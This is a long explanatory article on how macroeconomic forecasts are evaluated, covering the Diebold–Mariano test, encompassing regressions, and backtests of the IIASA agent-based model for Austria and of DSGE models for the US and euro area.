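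A Bayes factor takes account of how uncertain each forecast was as well as where it was centred. Suppose both models forecast growth of 0.5%, with bell-shaped uncertainty that has a standard deviation of 0.5 points in model A and 1.0 in model B. Their RMSEs are identical because an RMSE depends only on the central forecasts. If growth comes out at 0.6%, the density is about twice as high under A, and four such quarters give a Bayes factor of about 15 to 1 in favour of A. If growth in the fifth quarter is −1.5%, the density is about 200 times higher under B. The Bayes factor for all five quarters is then about 13 to 1 in favour of B, because A was overconfident and gave too little probability to a large error.

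### The Diebold–Mariano test

An improvement measured on a few dozen forecasts may be luck. The usual check is a test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. It starts from the difference between the two squared errors for each forecast:

d = rival's squared error − model's squared error

If the two sets of forecasts are equally accurate, d averages zero in the long run. The test statistic measures how far the average in the sample lies from zero:

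DM = √T × (average of d) / ω

T is the number of forecasts. The square of ω is the long-run variance of d:

ω² = γ₀ + 2 × (γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

Here h is the horizon in quarters, γ₀ is the variance of d, and γⱼ is the covariance between values of d j quarters apart. The covariances matter because forecasts for neighbouring quarters miss many of the same shocks, so large errors come in runs and the forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. The errors of good forecasts made h or more quarters apart share no shocks, so the sum stops at h − 1.

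The original test finds too many differences in small samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, introduced the correction that most studies now use. It replaces √T with

√(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T)

and compares the result with Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve. For 39 forecasts made one quarter ahead, the correction shrinks the statistic by about 1%. For 28 forecasts made 12 quarters ahead, it shrinks it by 41%.

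Suppose d for eight forecasts made one quarter ahead is 0.04, 0.00, 0.05, −0.03, 0.02, 0.06, −0.01 and 0.03. The average is 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.029, and the corrected statistic is √7 × 0.02 / 0.029 = 1.8. The p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least this large between equally accurate forecasts, is about 0.11. Now add a recession quarter in which the model does much better than its rival and d is 1.00. The average improvement rises more than sixfold, but the evidence for it weakens because the standard deviation rises more than tenfold. The statistic falls to 1.2 and the p-value rises to about 0.27.

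When the horizon is long and there are few forecasts, the estimate of ω² can be negative, because it adds up h − 1 covariances from a short series. The test statistic then can't be calculated. In the simulations in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017), the estimate at a horizon of six was negative in about 20% of samples of 16 forecasts and more than 40% of samples of eight, but rarely in samples of 64. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but this automatically counts the two sets of forecasts as different and so produces false findings. The simulations favoured a newer version of the test by Coroneo and Iacone, whose variance estimate is always positive.

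The test can also miss real differences. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu showed that the standard version rejects equal accuracy too rarely when the gap between the models changes over time, for example when one model does well in crises and badly in calm years.

Comparing an AR(1) with a VAR raises a separate problem, because the AR(1) is a VAR with most of its coefficients set to zero. If those coefficients really are zero, the two models' forecasts become the same as data accumulate, and the numerator and denominator of the test statistic both shrink toward zero. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) deals with this by adding a random disturbance to both.

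*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* argues that the Diebold-Mariano test is for comparing forecasts, not models, and that economists who want to choose between models have simpler and more convincing methods that use the full sample. On this view, a p-value from a backtest describes one set of forecasts and doesn't settle which model is closer to the truth.

### Whether a less accurate forecast still adds information

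A forecast with a higher RMSE can still be worth having if it errs at different times from its rival. Ray Fair and Robert Shiller proposed a regression in 1990 that looks for this. To compare forecasts made s quarters ahead, the researcher fits

actual change in log GDP over s quarters = a + b × (change forecast by model A) + c × (change forecast by model B) + error

and looks at b and c. Fair explains how to read them. If neither forecast contains useful information, both coefficients should be zero, and a is then simply the average change. If both are clearly above zero, each forecast contains something that the other lacks. If only b is, model B adds nothing to model A. A negative coefficient means that, once the other forecast is known, growth tended to be lower when this model forecast more of it. For horizons beyond one quarter, the researcher must also correct the standard errors for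 overlapping shocks. In his 2018 comparisons, DSGE forecasts of US GDP contained information that forecasts from past values alone did not.

The encompassing test, a close relative, looks for the best weighted average of two forecasts. If forecast 2 gets weight w and forecast 1 gets 1 − w, the weight that minimises the squared error is

w = (M₁ − C) / (M₁ + M₂ − 2C)

where M₁ and M₂ are the two mean squared errors and C is the average product of the two errors. Suppose the RMSEs are 1.0 and 1.2 and the correlation between the errors is 0.5, so that C is 0.6. The formula gives w = 0.4 / 1.24 = 0.32, and the combined forecast has an RMSE of 0.93. The forecast that was 20% worse has reduced the better one's error by 7%. It would be useless only if the correlation were 0.83, because C would then equal M₁ and w would be zero.

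### The IIASA model in Austria

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, tested the IIASA model on Austria, a country of about 8.8 million people whose exports are worth 52% of GDP. The model contains one simulated agent for each real person, firm and public body, with the firms sorted into 62 industries. The researchers chose 39 starting quarters, from the first quarter of 2010 to the third quarter of 2019. For each one, they set up the model to match the Austrian economy at that time, ran it 500 times for up to 12 quarters, and averaged the runs to get the forecast. Because they scored forecasts only through the end of 2019, there are 39 forecasts one quarter ahead but only 28 twelve quarters ahead.

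Poledna and colleagues used revised data, mainly because Austria's input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, appear four to five years late. They also calibrated the industry figures to the calendar year of each starting quarter, so a run starting in early 2010 uses annual figures that include the rest of 2010. This probably helps the IIASA model only a little, since an industry's mix of inputs changes slowly. They left a real-time test for later work.

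The first rival was a VAR(1), which uses one quarter of history, with eight series: Austrian GDP, inflation, government consumption, exports and imports, euro-area GDP and inflation, and a short-term interest rate. It has 72 coefficients and was first estimated on only 53 quarters of data. Twelve quarters ahead, the IIASA model's error in the log level of GDP was 49.2% lower than the VAR's, with a p-value of 0.50. In a separate comparison, the IIASA model's error at the same horizon was 2.7% higher than that of an AR(1) in GDP growth, with a p-value of 0.97.

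Both percentages describe the same forecasts. The VAR(1)'s RMSE was 5.83 and the AR(1)'s was 2.89, so the IIASA model's own RMSE is

5.83 × (1 − 0.492) = 2.96

2.89 × (1 + 0.027) = 2.97

The two results differ only because of rounding. The AR(1), which has two coefficients and no economic theory, beats the VAR(1) by 50.4%. Almost any sensible forecast would have beaten this VAR(1) by about half, so the IIASA model's 49% improvement mainly reflects how poor the VAR(1) was.

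The same arithmetic gives the RMSE of each model in the study. One is a vector error correction model (VECM), a VAR with extra terms that pull the series back towards stable long-run relationships between their levels. Another is a Smets–Wouters-style DSGE model of Austria and the rest of the euro area, which uses 13 series.

| Quarters ahead | VAR(1) | AR(1) | VECM | DSGE | IIASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
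| 1 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.26 | 0.77 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 4.06 | 2.12 | 1.34 | 2.16 | 2.19 |
| 12 | 5.83 | 2.89 | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.96 |

One quarter ahead, the VAR(1)'s error is 13% smaller than the AR(1)'s, but the VAR(1) quickly falls behind at longer horizons. The IIASA model beats the VAR(1) at four of the five horizons and the AR(1) at one, which is the same contrast as in the percentages.

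The difference in accuracy between each structural model and the AR(1) is not statistically significant at any horizon. The table shows relative improvements in GDP forecasts, with p-values in brackets.

| Quarters ahead | DSGE against AR(1) | IIASA against AR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.1% (0.93) | +1.7% (0.88) |
| 2 | −5.7% (0.70) | −1.8% (0.90) |
| 4 | −8.2% (0.76) | −5.5% (0.81) |
| 8 | −2.0% (0.97) | −3.4% (0.95) |
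| 12 | +3.7% (0.97) | −2.7% (0.97) |

The DSGE model would have scored +52% against the VAR(1) at 12 quarters, slightly more than the IIASA model did. Poledna and colleagues expect that their DSGE model could be improved by adding financial frictions, differences between households, and expectations that are not fully rational, all of which it leaves out.

The IIASA model tracks the AR(1) closely partly because of how it is built. Its firms and households forecast output and inflation with AR(1) rules, and each firm plans to supply last quarter's demand plus the growth it expects. Exports, imports and government consumption also follow AR(1) processes. Poledna and colleagues note that growth two to three years ahead comes mostly from the agents' expectations and their reactions to shocks, and that very persistent expectations are nearly self-fulfilling. Much of the GDP forecast is therefore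 an extrapolation of past output, run through a detailed set of accounts.

The VECM, a purely statistical model, gives the most accurate GDP forecasts in the study. Its error is lower than the AR(1)'s by 24% at one quarter, 39% at four and 29% at twelve. Poledna and colleagues tested the VECM only against the VAR(1), so there is no p-value for those gaps. Still, it was clearly possible to forecast Austrian GDP from past data more accurately than the AR(1) did.

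Descriptions of the study differ in how much they claim. The abstract of the working paper, Poledna, Miess and Hommes (2020), *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model*, said that the model could "in the long run significantly outperform" VAR and DSGE benchmarks. The 2023 article says only that the model can compete with them, which fits the article's p-values. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona also describe the model as competing with VAR and DSGE models, but they leave out the AR(1), a two-coefficient rule that did equally well.

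### Why ten years of forecasts contain few tests

A 49% improvement can have a p-value of 0.50 because the study has little independent evidence at the 12-quarter horizon. The scoring period of 39 quarters fits only three separate 12-quarter windows, and the study gets 28 forecasts by using windows that overlap. Forecasts that start in the first and second quarters of 2012, for example, share 11 of their 12 quarters, so a slump in 2013 makes both less accurate.

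If quarterly shocks are independent and each has a lasting effect on the level of GDP, the errors of two 12-quarter-ahead forecasts have a correlation of 11/12 when the forecasts start one quarter apart and 10/12 when they start two quarters apart. The correlations between their squared errors are the squares of these. Summed over the whole sample, they imply that the 28 overlapping forecasts give about as much information about the typical squared error as four independent ones would. The one-quarter-ahead forecasts don't overlap, so all 39 count as independent.

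At two quarters, the VECM's error was 37.7% lower than the VAR(1)'s, with a p-value of 0.02. At 12 quarters, it was 64.6% lower, but the p-value was 0.26. Estimating the long-run variance at 12 quarters requires 11 covariances from 28 observations, and that horizon is well beyond those that Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse simulated. We therefore cannot use any of the 12-quarter p-values to tell a useless improvement from a valuable one with much confidence.

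### Errors that grow too fast

If GDP growth had no momentum, the error in forecasts of the level of GDP would grow with the square root of the horizon. In Austria, the AR(1) model's error grew faster than that.

| Quarters ahead | AR(1)'s RMSE | 0.52 × square root of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 2.12 | 1.47 |
| 12 | 2.89 | 1.80 |

Momentum accounts for some of the gap, but no single value of φ fits the errors at both two and 12 quarters. The rise in error from one quarter to two fits a φ of only about 0.1, which would give an error of about 2.0 at 12 quarters. A φ of 0.4 would match the 12-quarter figure but give an error of 0.89 at two quarters instead of 0.77.

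The pattern suggests that the quarterly errors had the same sign for years, as happens when a forecaster misjudges long-run growth. The AR(1)'s estimate of average growth came partly from the years before the financial crisis, and its 12-quarter forecasts were too high by 1.3 points on average. This bias accounts for about a fifth of the squared error at that horizon. The rest of the excess may come from a few long stretches of weak or strong growth, which overlapping windows count many times.

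The IIASA model's forecasts at the same horizon were about 1.5 points too low on average. Neither model beats the other, but a simple average of their forecasts would have had almost no bias. Comparing the two models' RMSEs can't show that gain.

### Forecasts that start with the right trade figures

Poledna and colleagues also tested the models using the actual future paths of exports, imports and government consumption, which no forecaster has. The benchmark was an AR(1) with these three series added as known inputs, while the DSGE model received only exports and imports. These conditional forecasts show how well a model predicts the rest of the economy once it has the right figures for trade.

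| Quarters ahead | AR(1) with known inputs | DSGE | IIASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 1.19 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 12 | 1.44 | 0.97 | 1.26 |

At 12 quarters, the extra information cut the AR(1)'s error by half, the IIASA model's by 57% and the DSGE model's by 65%. Most of the error in forecasting Austrian GDP three years ahead is therefore associated with errors in forecasting trade. Some of it may still have come from within Austria, because imports rise when Austrians spend more and so also reflect the domestic economy, and because exports, imports and government consumption are themselves parts of GDP.

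The VAR(1) gained most. Supplying it with the same three series cut its 12-quarter error from 5.83 to 1.44, the same as the AR(1)'s. Its own export forecasts had been off by 18.9 points at that horizon, which is a likely reason its GDP forecasts were so poor.

The structural models now have lower errors than the benchmark at longer horizons. The IIASA model's error is 13.2% lower at eight quarters and 12.3% lower at 12, but the p-values are 0.63 and 0.65. The DSGE model's error is 32.6% lower at 12 quarters, with a p-value of 0.01. This is the only significant GDP result for either structural model against an AR(1)-type benchmark. This test alone includes ten such comparisons (two models at five horizons). If they were independent and all the models were equally accurate, there would be about a one in ten chance of getting at least one p-value that low.

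The DSGE model's other forecasts give more reason for caution. The model can't directly take a given path for trade as an input, so Poledna and colleagues chose consumption shocks in Austria and the euro area that made its exports and imports match that path. As a result, its error for household consumption at 12 quarters was about three and a half times the benchmark's. A forecast can be accurate for total GDP but badly wrong for its largest component if the errors in the parts offset each other. A central bank estimating how a fall in exports would affect household spending therefore couldn't rely on the GDP score.

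## DSGE models re-run on past US and euro-area data

In Austria, a DSGE model forecast GDP about as well as an AR(1), but that test covered one small economy over ten years. Economists have run many more backtests for the United States, most with the same DSGE model and many with real-time data.

### The Smets–Wouters model

Early DSGE models were small, and economists thought they were too simple for practical forecasting. Smets and Wouters (2007), in *Shocks and Frictions in US Business Cycles*, did much to change that view. They estimated a larger model on seven quarterly US series from 1966 to 2004: GDP, consumption, investment, real wages, hours worked, prices and the Federal Reserve's policy rate.

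The households and firms in the model plan ahead but can't adjust at once. Only some firms can reset their prices in a given quarter, and the rest raise them partly in line with past inflation. Wages work the same way. Households judge their consumption against what they are used to, and changing investment quickly is expensive. These frictions spread the effect of a shock over several quarters, so GDP in the model has some momentum. All the fluctuations come from seven kinds of shock, the same as the number of data series.

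The theory also reduces the number of parameters to estimate. Edge and Gürkaynak (2010), in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, count 36 estimated parameters in the DSGE model, 17 of which describe the shocks, plus five that the modeller fixes in advance. The seven-series VAR has 203. The DSGE model could therefore forecast better than a VAR simply because it has fewer parameters to estimate, even if its account of households and firms is wrong. A BVAR also limits overfitting but uses no economic theory, so it is the more informative comparison.

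Smets and Wouters found that their DSGE model was about level with BVARs on marginal likelihood, the probability used to compute a Bayes factor. In a backtest with forecasts from 1990 to 2004, it was more accurate than ordinary VARs, especially at medium horizons. An earlier draft said the model could "outperform" both VARs and BVARs, but the published abstract says only that it can "compete" with BVARs. Poledna and colleagues toned down their claims for the IIASA model in the same way.

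Even the weaker claim was enough for central banks to take DSGE forecasts seriously, and many built their own models. But Smets and Wouters chose their equations and prior ranges to suit data that ran to 2004. Their backtest over the same years therefore benefited from information that a real forecaster would not have had, even though each forecast used a model estimated only on earlier data.

### Forecasts on the Federal Reserve's dates

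Before each meeting on interest rates, the Federal Reserve's staff write a detailed forecast, known until 2010 as the Greenbook. Earlier studies had rated these forecasts highly, which made them a demanding benchmark. Edge, Kiley and Laforte compared them with forecasts from the Federal Reserve Board's own DSGE model for 1996–2002 and found the model's forecasts competitive and often better. Researchers at the central banks of Sweden and New Zealand reported similar results for their models.

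Edge and Gürkaynak re-estimated the Smets–Wouters model at each of the 104 Greenbook dates from January 1992 to December 2004, using real-time data going back to 1965. They did the same for a BVAR with the same seven series. For GDP growth, the DSGE model had a lower RMSE than both the BVAR and the Greenbook staff forecast at every horizon, but only its lead over the BVAR was statistically significant.

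They then asked how good the best forecast was. For each method and horizon, they fitted

actual growth = a + b × forecast growth + error

A perfect forecast would have a = 0, b = 1 and an R² of 100%, where R² is the share of the variation in growth that the fitted line explains.

| Quarters ahead | DSGE: b | DSGE: R² | BVAR: b | BVAR: R² | Fed staff: b | Fed staff: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
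| 1 | 0.37 | 8% | 0.04 | 0% | 0.64 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 9% | −0.06 | 0% | 0.26 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 7% | 0.09 | 1% | −0.08 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 8% | 0.08 | 1% | −0.12 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.49 | 7% | 0.11 | 1% | −0.42 | 2% |
| 6 | 0.55 | 6% | 0.04 | 0% | 0.00 | 0% |

The staff forecasts did best one quarter ahead, which here means the quarter in progress. Beyond that, they had no relation to actual outcomes, and the BVAR forecasts had none at any horizon.

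The DSGE model looks better, with an R² of 6–9% throughout, but the R² overstates its accuracy because it describes the forecasts after a correction that nobody could have made at the time. A slope of 0.5 means that when the model forecast growth 1 point above average, growth tended to come out 0.5 points above average. The model's forecast was then 0.5 points too high and a forecast of average growth was 0.5 points too low, so the two were equally accurate. Even without bias, a forecast needs a slope above 0.5 to beat the constant average, and the DSGE model's slopes are almost all at or below that line. A forecaster who had known to halve the model's deviations from average would have had a skill of 6–9%, but the uncorrected forecasts had a skill of about zero.

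Edge and Gürkaynak compared the models with a constant forecast equal to average growth over 1992–2006, which no one could have known in advance. For GDP growth, the RMSEs of the DSGE model and the constant forecast were statistically indistinguishable.

The slopes are imprecise, with standard errors of about 0.3 beyond the first quarter, so the true value could be close to either zero or one. But a few odd quarters don't explain the poor fit. When Edge and Gürkaynak picked out the forecasts made each January for the first quarter of the next year, which don't overlap, most of the errors were close to or above 1 percentage point at an annual rate.

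Edge and Gürkaynak attribute the result mainly to the Great Moderation, the period from the mid-1980s until the financial crisis when US growth and inflation were unusually steady. They cite work by Peter Tulip which found that the predictable part of growth had shrunk the most. They also argue that a correct model might forecast no better in such a period.

Extending the test to 2010 hardly changed the results. Greenbooks for those years were still secret, so Edge and Gürkaynak used the Blue Chip survey, a monthly poll of about 50 banks, companies and consultancies. All the year-ahead forecasts missed the recession that began in late 2007, and later ones missed its severity. The Blue Chip forecasts became more accurate as each quarter approached, because the forecasters could see monthly data and the news. The DSGE and BVAR forecasts didn't improve, because the only new data those models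 used within a quarter were revisions to earlier quarters. The DSGE model also had no financial sector.

### Winning against rivals and having skill

Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Rossi (2013), in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, used an improved version of the same real-time data to examine which benchmark the DSGE model should be compared with. They corrected jumps in the population series that appeared whenever the census found people it had missed, which matters because the model forecasts GDP per person. They re-estimated every model on the latest 20 years of data at each date and forecast from 1992 to 2007, stopping before the financial crisis.

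The table shows the DSGE model's relative improvement over each benchmark. The simplest benchmarks are an autoregression in growth with one or two lags and a random walk in growth. The others are a VAR with three series (growth, inflation and the interest rate) and the seven-series BVAR.

| Quarters ahead | DSGE model's RMSE | Over autoregression | Over 3-series VAR | Over 7-series BVAR | Over random walk |
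|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | −6% | +8% | +33% | +6% |
| 2 | 0.46 | +10% | +24% | +37% | +29% |
| 3 | 0.46 | +14% | +29% | +29% | +27% |
| 4 | 0.46 | +13% | +32% | +24% | +30% |
| 5 | 0.48 | −2% | +19% | +25% | +32% |
| 6 | 0.48 | +8% | +28% | +8% | +29% |
| 8 | 0.51 | +6% | +37% | +10% | +31% |

The DSGE model beats the autoregression at most horizons beyond the first quarter, but never by a statistically significant margin (the smallest p-value is 0.16). It beats the BVAR by a large and significant margin up to four quarters ahead. The BVAR, the literature's standard benchmark, was therefore weaker for GDP than an autoregression with a few coefficients.

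Gürkaynak and colleagues suggest that part of the DSGE model's success against BVARs may reflect a bad choice of starting assumption for the BVAR. That assumption, taken from Smets and Wouters, pulls each series towards a random walk. This suits interest rates, which move slowly, but a random walk forecasts GDP growth poorly.

These wins are compatible with Edge and Gürkaynak's finding of almost no skill. If growth had a standard deviation of 0.46 points, a forecast of average growth would have an RMSE of 0.46. Four quarters ahead, the DSGE model's RMSE is also 0.46, so its skill would be zero. The BVAR's RMSE is 0.60, which would give a skill of −72%. The DSGE model's error is 24% smaller than the BVAR's because the BVAR would be much less accurate than a forecast of average growth. A central bank that must publish a forecast should choose the DSGE model over the BVAR, but it should know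 that the DSGE forecast adds almost nothing to average growth, which the 2013 study did not include in its comparison.

The ranking also changed over time, and no method was the most accurate throughout. In tests on seven-year windows, the DSGE model's inflation forecasts got worse relative to the simpler models' as the sample went on. Gürkaynak and colleagues think this may be because the later years came after Smets and Wouters had built the model. The DSGE model's GDP forecasts, however, improved relative to the simpler models' towards the end.

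### Four US models against the Fed staff

A result for one DSGE model might not hold for others. Wolters (2013), in *Evaluating point and density forecasts of DSGE models*, tested four DSGE models on real-time data for 123 Federal Reserve meetings between 1984 and 2000.

Wolters re-estimated four DSGE models on a moving window of 80 quarters. Two are small and use only growth, inflation and the interest rate. In the first, all decisions are forward-looking. In the second, by Jeffrey Fuhrer, demand depends mostly on the past, and workers compare their wage contracts with recent and expected ones. The third is the Smets–Wouters model, and the fourth is the Federal Reserve Board's EDO model, which uses 11 series and has two production sectors with different rates of technical progress.

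The table shows the relative improvement over the Fed staff's forecasts of GDP growth. One quarter has been added to each horizon in the original. The last column is for a BVAR that uses the same seven series as Smets–Wouters.

| Quarters ahead | Small forward-looking | Fuhrer | Smets–Wouters | EDO | 7-series BVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −41% | −32% | −43% | −40% | −34% |
| 2 | −9% | −22% | −5% | −4% | −11% |
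| 3 | −5% | −10% | +8% | −1% | −2% |
| 4 | +1% | −9% | +14% | +6% | +3% |
| 5 | 0% | −5% | +11% | +5% | +1% |
| 6 | −2% | −6% | +11% | +1% | +8% |

Federal Reserve staff forecast GDP growth for the current quarter much more accurately than any of the models, and only at this horizon are the gaps clearly significant. Edge and Gürkaynak found no such gap in a later sample period, and the studies don't establish why the results differ. Wolters did find that a commonly used data set understated the accuracy of the staff's GDP nowcasts, and replaced its figures with those from the original Greenbooks.

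The staff's lead disappears quickly. Wolters gave the models the staff's estimate of the current quarter as if it were data, and forecast again from there. This improved the forecasts of inflation and interest rates, which are persistent, a good deal, but it hardly changed the forecasts of growth. The Smets–Wouters model's error for growth four quarters ahead was 14% below the staff's with or without the extra quarter. Knowing the present precisely does little to improve forecasts of growth beyond the next quarter or so, as the low φ of US growth implies.

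The BVAR did much better here than in the 2013 study by Gürkaynak and colleagues. The Smets–Wouters model's error was at most 11% below the BVAR's at any horizon, and 7% above it in the first quarter. The two studies cover different periods and use different starting assumptions for the BVAR. Wolters pulled growth towards its average instead of towards a random walk. Across all four models, he found no systematic difference in GDP accuracy between a DSGE model and a BVAR of the same size. He concludes that the theory does no harm to forecasts and makes them easier to interpret.

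Wolters also averaged the four models' forecasts. No model was best throughout the sample, and no one could have known at the start which would be most accurate. In the 2012 version of the paper, Wolters reports that a simple average was as accurate for growth as the best single model, and more accurate than the Fed staff's forecasts. Every model overstated the uncertainty around its forecasts. One likely reason is that the estimation windows included the turbulent early 1980s, while most of the forecasts were for calmer years.

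### What DSGE forecasts add to past values

Fair tested several of these forecasts with the Fair–Shiller regression, which estimates how much weight to give each of two forecasts. He used four sets: Wolters's Smets–Wouters forecasts; a similar set for 1994–2008 by Kolasa, Rubaszek and Skrzypczyński; Edge and Gürkaynak's longer set; and forecasts from a New York Fed model that adds financial frictions to Smets–Wouters.

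For the competing forecast, Fair split GDP into ten components, such as exports, housing investment and spending on services, forecast each using only its own last four quarters, and added up the results. An asterisk marks a weight at least two standard errors from zero.

| DSGE forecasts | Quarters ahead | Weight on DSGE | Weight on past values | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolters, 1984–2002 | 2 | 0.33* | 0.34 | 13% |
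| | 4 | 0.33* | −0.48 | 8% |
| | 9 | 0.29* | −1.61* | 21% |
| Kolasa and co-authors, 1994–2008 | 2 | 0.66* | 0.52 | 31% |
| | 5 | 1.01* | −0.21 | 41% |
| Edge and Gürkaynak, 1992–2010 | 2 | 0.52* | 1.10* | 31% |
| | 4 | 0.92* | 0.23 | 28% |
| | 8 | 1.50* | −0.44 | 50% |
| New York Fed, 1992–2016 | 2 | 1.12* | 0.38 | 59% |
| | 4 | 1.08* | −0.04 | 43% |
| | 8 | 0.90* | −0.30 | 25% |
| | 12 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 20% |

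The DSGE forecasts are informative in every row, and the forecasts from past values almost never add information. The one clear exception is two quarters ahead in Edge and Gürkaynak's set, where the forecast from past values had a weight of 1.10. A plain autoregression for total GDP did even worse against the DSGE models. For the price level, however, an autoregression beat the DSGE forecasts.

This is the best evidence in favour of DSGE forecasts of US GDP, but the regression chooses the weights after the event, so it measures how informative the forecasts are once they have been corrected with hindsight. In Wolters's calm period the best weight was about a third, so a user who took the forecasts at face value would have overreacted to them. The weights approach 1 in the periods that include the recession of 2008–09, when GDP fell a long way and then grew slowly. That episode supplies much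 of the variation that the forecasts explain. The 66 forecasts made eight quarters ahead cover little more than eight separate two-year windows, and only one or two of those include the slump.

The New York Fed set has another advantage because some of its information came from professional forecasters. While US interest rates were near zero, the model used the Blue Chip forecasters' expectations of interest rates, and of inflation over the next ten years, as data.

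Fair also tested the components of the New York Fed's GDP forecasts. Two and four quarters ahead, the DSGE forecasts of investment added no information beyond past values, and neither did those of the combined remainder, which includes trade, inventories and government spending. The consumption forecasts did add information. As in the Austrian test, a good forecast of total GDP didn't guarantee good forecasts of its parts.

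### Adding a financial sector after 2008

In *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting*, Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012) survey how well these models have forecast and add a real-time test of the Smets–Wouters model on data up to 2011. They also added more series to the model, including expectations of long-run inflation and growth, and looked closely at 2008. They were optimistic about DSGE forecasts, and Gürkaynak and colleagues describe them as wanting these forecasts to become the new benchmark.

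The version that did well in the crisis contains lenders who charge riskier borrowers more, and it uses data on credit spreads, the extra interest those borrowers pay over a safe rate. Spreads widen when lenders get worried, and they are available daily, months before GDP figures. In a post for the New York Fed, Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide showed that once the model had the spreads and the policy rate for the fourth quarter of 2008, its forecast of that quarter was about the same as the Blue Chip average. They called this "a small achievement", since the survey's forecasters had probably watched the Fed chairman and the Treasury secretary describe the crisis on television.

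The forecasting gain from adding a financial sector is smaller than it looks, because economists added it after they had seen a financial crisis. Edge and Gürkaynak anticipated this problem, writing that the real test of the next generation of models would be the first business cycle after their creation. Del Negro and co-authors later found that the version with financial frictions forecast well during financial turmoil but less well in quiet times.

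### Weighted combinations for the euro area

The euro area has a much shorter history, so researchers extend its data backwards by adding up member countries' figures. In *Macroeconomic forecasting in the euro area using predictive combinations of DSGE models* (2023), Čapek, Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues used such data for 19 countries from 1970 to early 2019. They re-estimated six DSGE models each quarter and forecast GDP growth from 1990 onwards. They used revised data rather than the figures available at the time of each forecast, so later revisions could influence the forecasts.

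They also tried five ways of combining the models:

- An equal average gives each model one sixth of the weight.
- Dynamic averaging gives more weight to models that have forecast well recently. Performance a year ago counts about 80% as much as the latest quarter's.
- A prediction pool looks for the weights that would have worked best in the past. In practice it nearly always put most of the weight on one model at a time.
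- Bayesian predictive synthesis treats the forecasts as inputs to a regression whose coefficients drift, and some of the weights can be negative.
- A method called DECO also lets the weights drift, but keeps them positive and makes them add up to one.

The table shows improvements over the Smets–Wouters model in forecasting GDP growth. That model's RMSE was 0.51 one quarter ahead and 0.57 four quarters ahead.

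| Model or combination | Series used | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic three-equation model | 3 | +11.5% | +3.7% |
| Small model with a moving inflation target | 3 | +6.2% | +0.4% |
| Model with money and financial frictions | 5 | −27.7% | −11.5% |
| Smets–Wouters type with two investment shocks | 8 | −20.6% | −14.8% |
| Smets–Wouters with financial frictions | 9 | −6.9% | −3.7% |
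| Equal average | | −7.4% | −8.9% |
| Dynamic averaging | | +7.2% | −1.5% |
| Prediction pool | | +5.8% | −0.5% |
| Bayesian predictive synthesis | | −0.3% | +2.6% |
| DECO | | +5.1% | |

The study's smallest model, which has three equations, gave the best GDP forecasts both one and four quarters ahead, beating all the combinations. Its lead over Smets–Wouters is significant only at the 10% level at one quarter and isn't significant at four. The one-quarter advantage is much clearer in the probability forecasts, where the smaller model's log score averaged 0.10 higher per quarter. Over a hundred quarters, that makes a Bayes factor of more than 20,000 to 1.

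The equal average, which had worked well for Wolters, was less accurate than Smets–Wouters alone. His four US models were fairly close in accuracy, but two of the six here had errors more than 20% larger one quarter ahead, and an equal average gives those two the same weight as the rest. The combinations were more useful for interest rates, where predictive synthesis cut the error four quarters ahead by a third.

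Čapek and colleagues compared the DSGE models only with each other, so their GDP results don't show whether any of them would beat an AR(1). Other euro-area studies include statistical models. Christoffel, Coenen and Warne found that the European Central Bank's own DSGE model predicted a set of 12 variables well compared with such models. Berg (2015), in *Multivariate Forecasting with BVARs and DSGE Models*, scored forecasts of several series jointly and found both types of model accurate, but his benchmark was an unrestricted VAR, which is a weak one.

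The more recent *Macroeconomic forecasting during recessions and expansions* (Čapek, Chalmovianský and Reichel, *Economic Inquiry*) covers the widest range of models, comparing 11 DSGE models and two BVARs for both the United States and the euro area. No model was best overall. Small models did well in stable periods and at short horizons, while DSGE models with financial frictions, a flexible inflation target or a detailed labour market improved forecasts in recessions. The BVARs were strongest for interest rates, mainly in expansions. Covid-specific shocks improved forecasts temporarily.

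The study concludes that central banks should keep several kinds of model. To use a small model in good times and a rich one in recessions, forecasters would have to know that a recession was coming before they chose the model, and predicting the recession is most of the problem. Scoring forecasts only in recessions is also risky, because it rewards any model that tends to predict bad outcomes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* examines this effect.

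### The pattern by horizon, and where simple models won

Wolters reports errors in annualized growth, which are roughly comparable with those of Gürkaynak and colleagues once divided by four. After this adjustment, the two backtests of the Smets–Wouters model match closely, although they cover different years.

| Quarters ahead | Smets–Wouters, 1992–2007 | Smets–Wouters, 1984–2000 | Fed staff, 1984–2000 |
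|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

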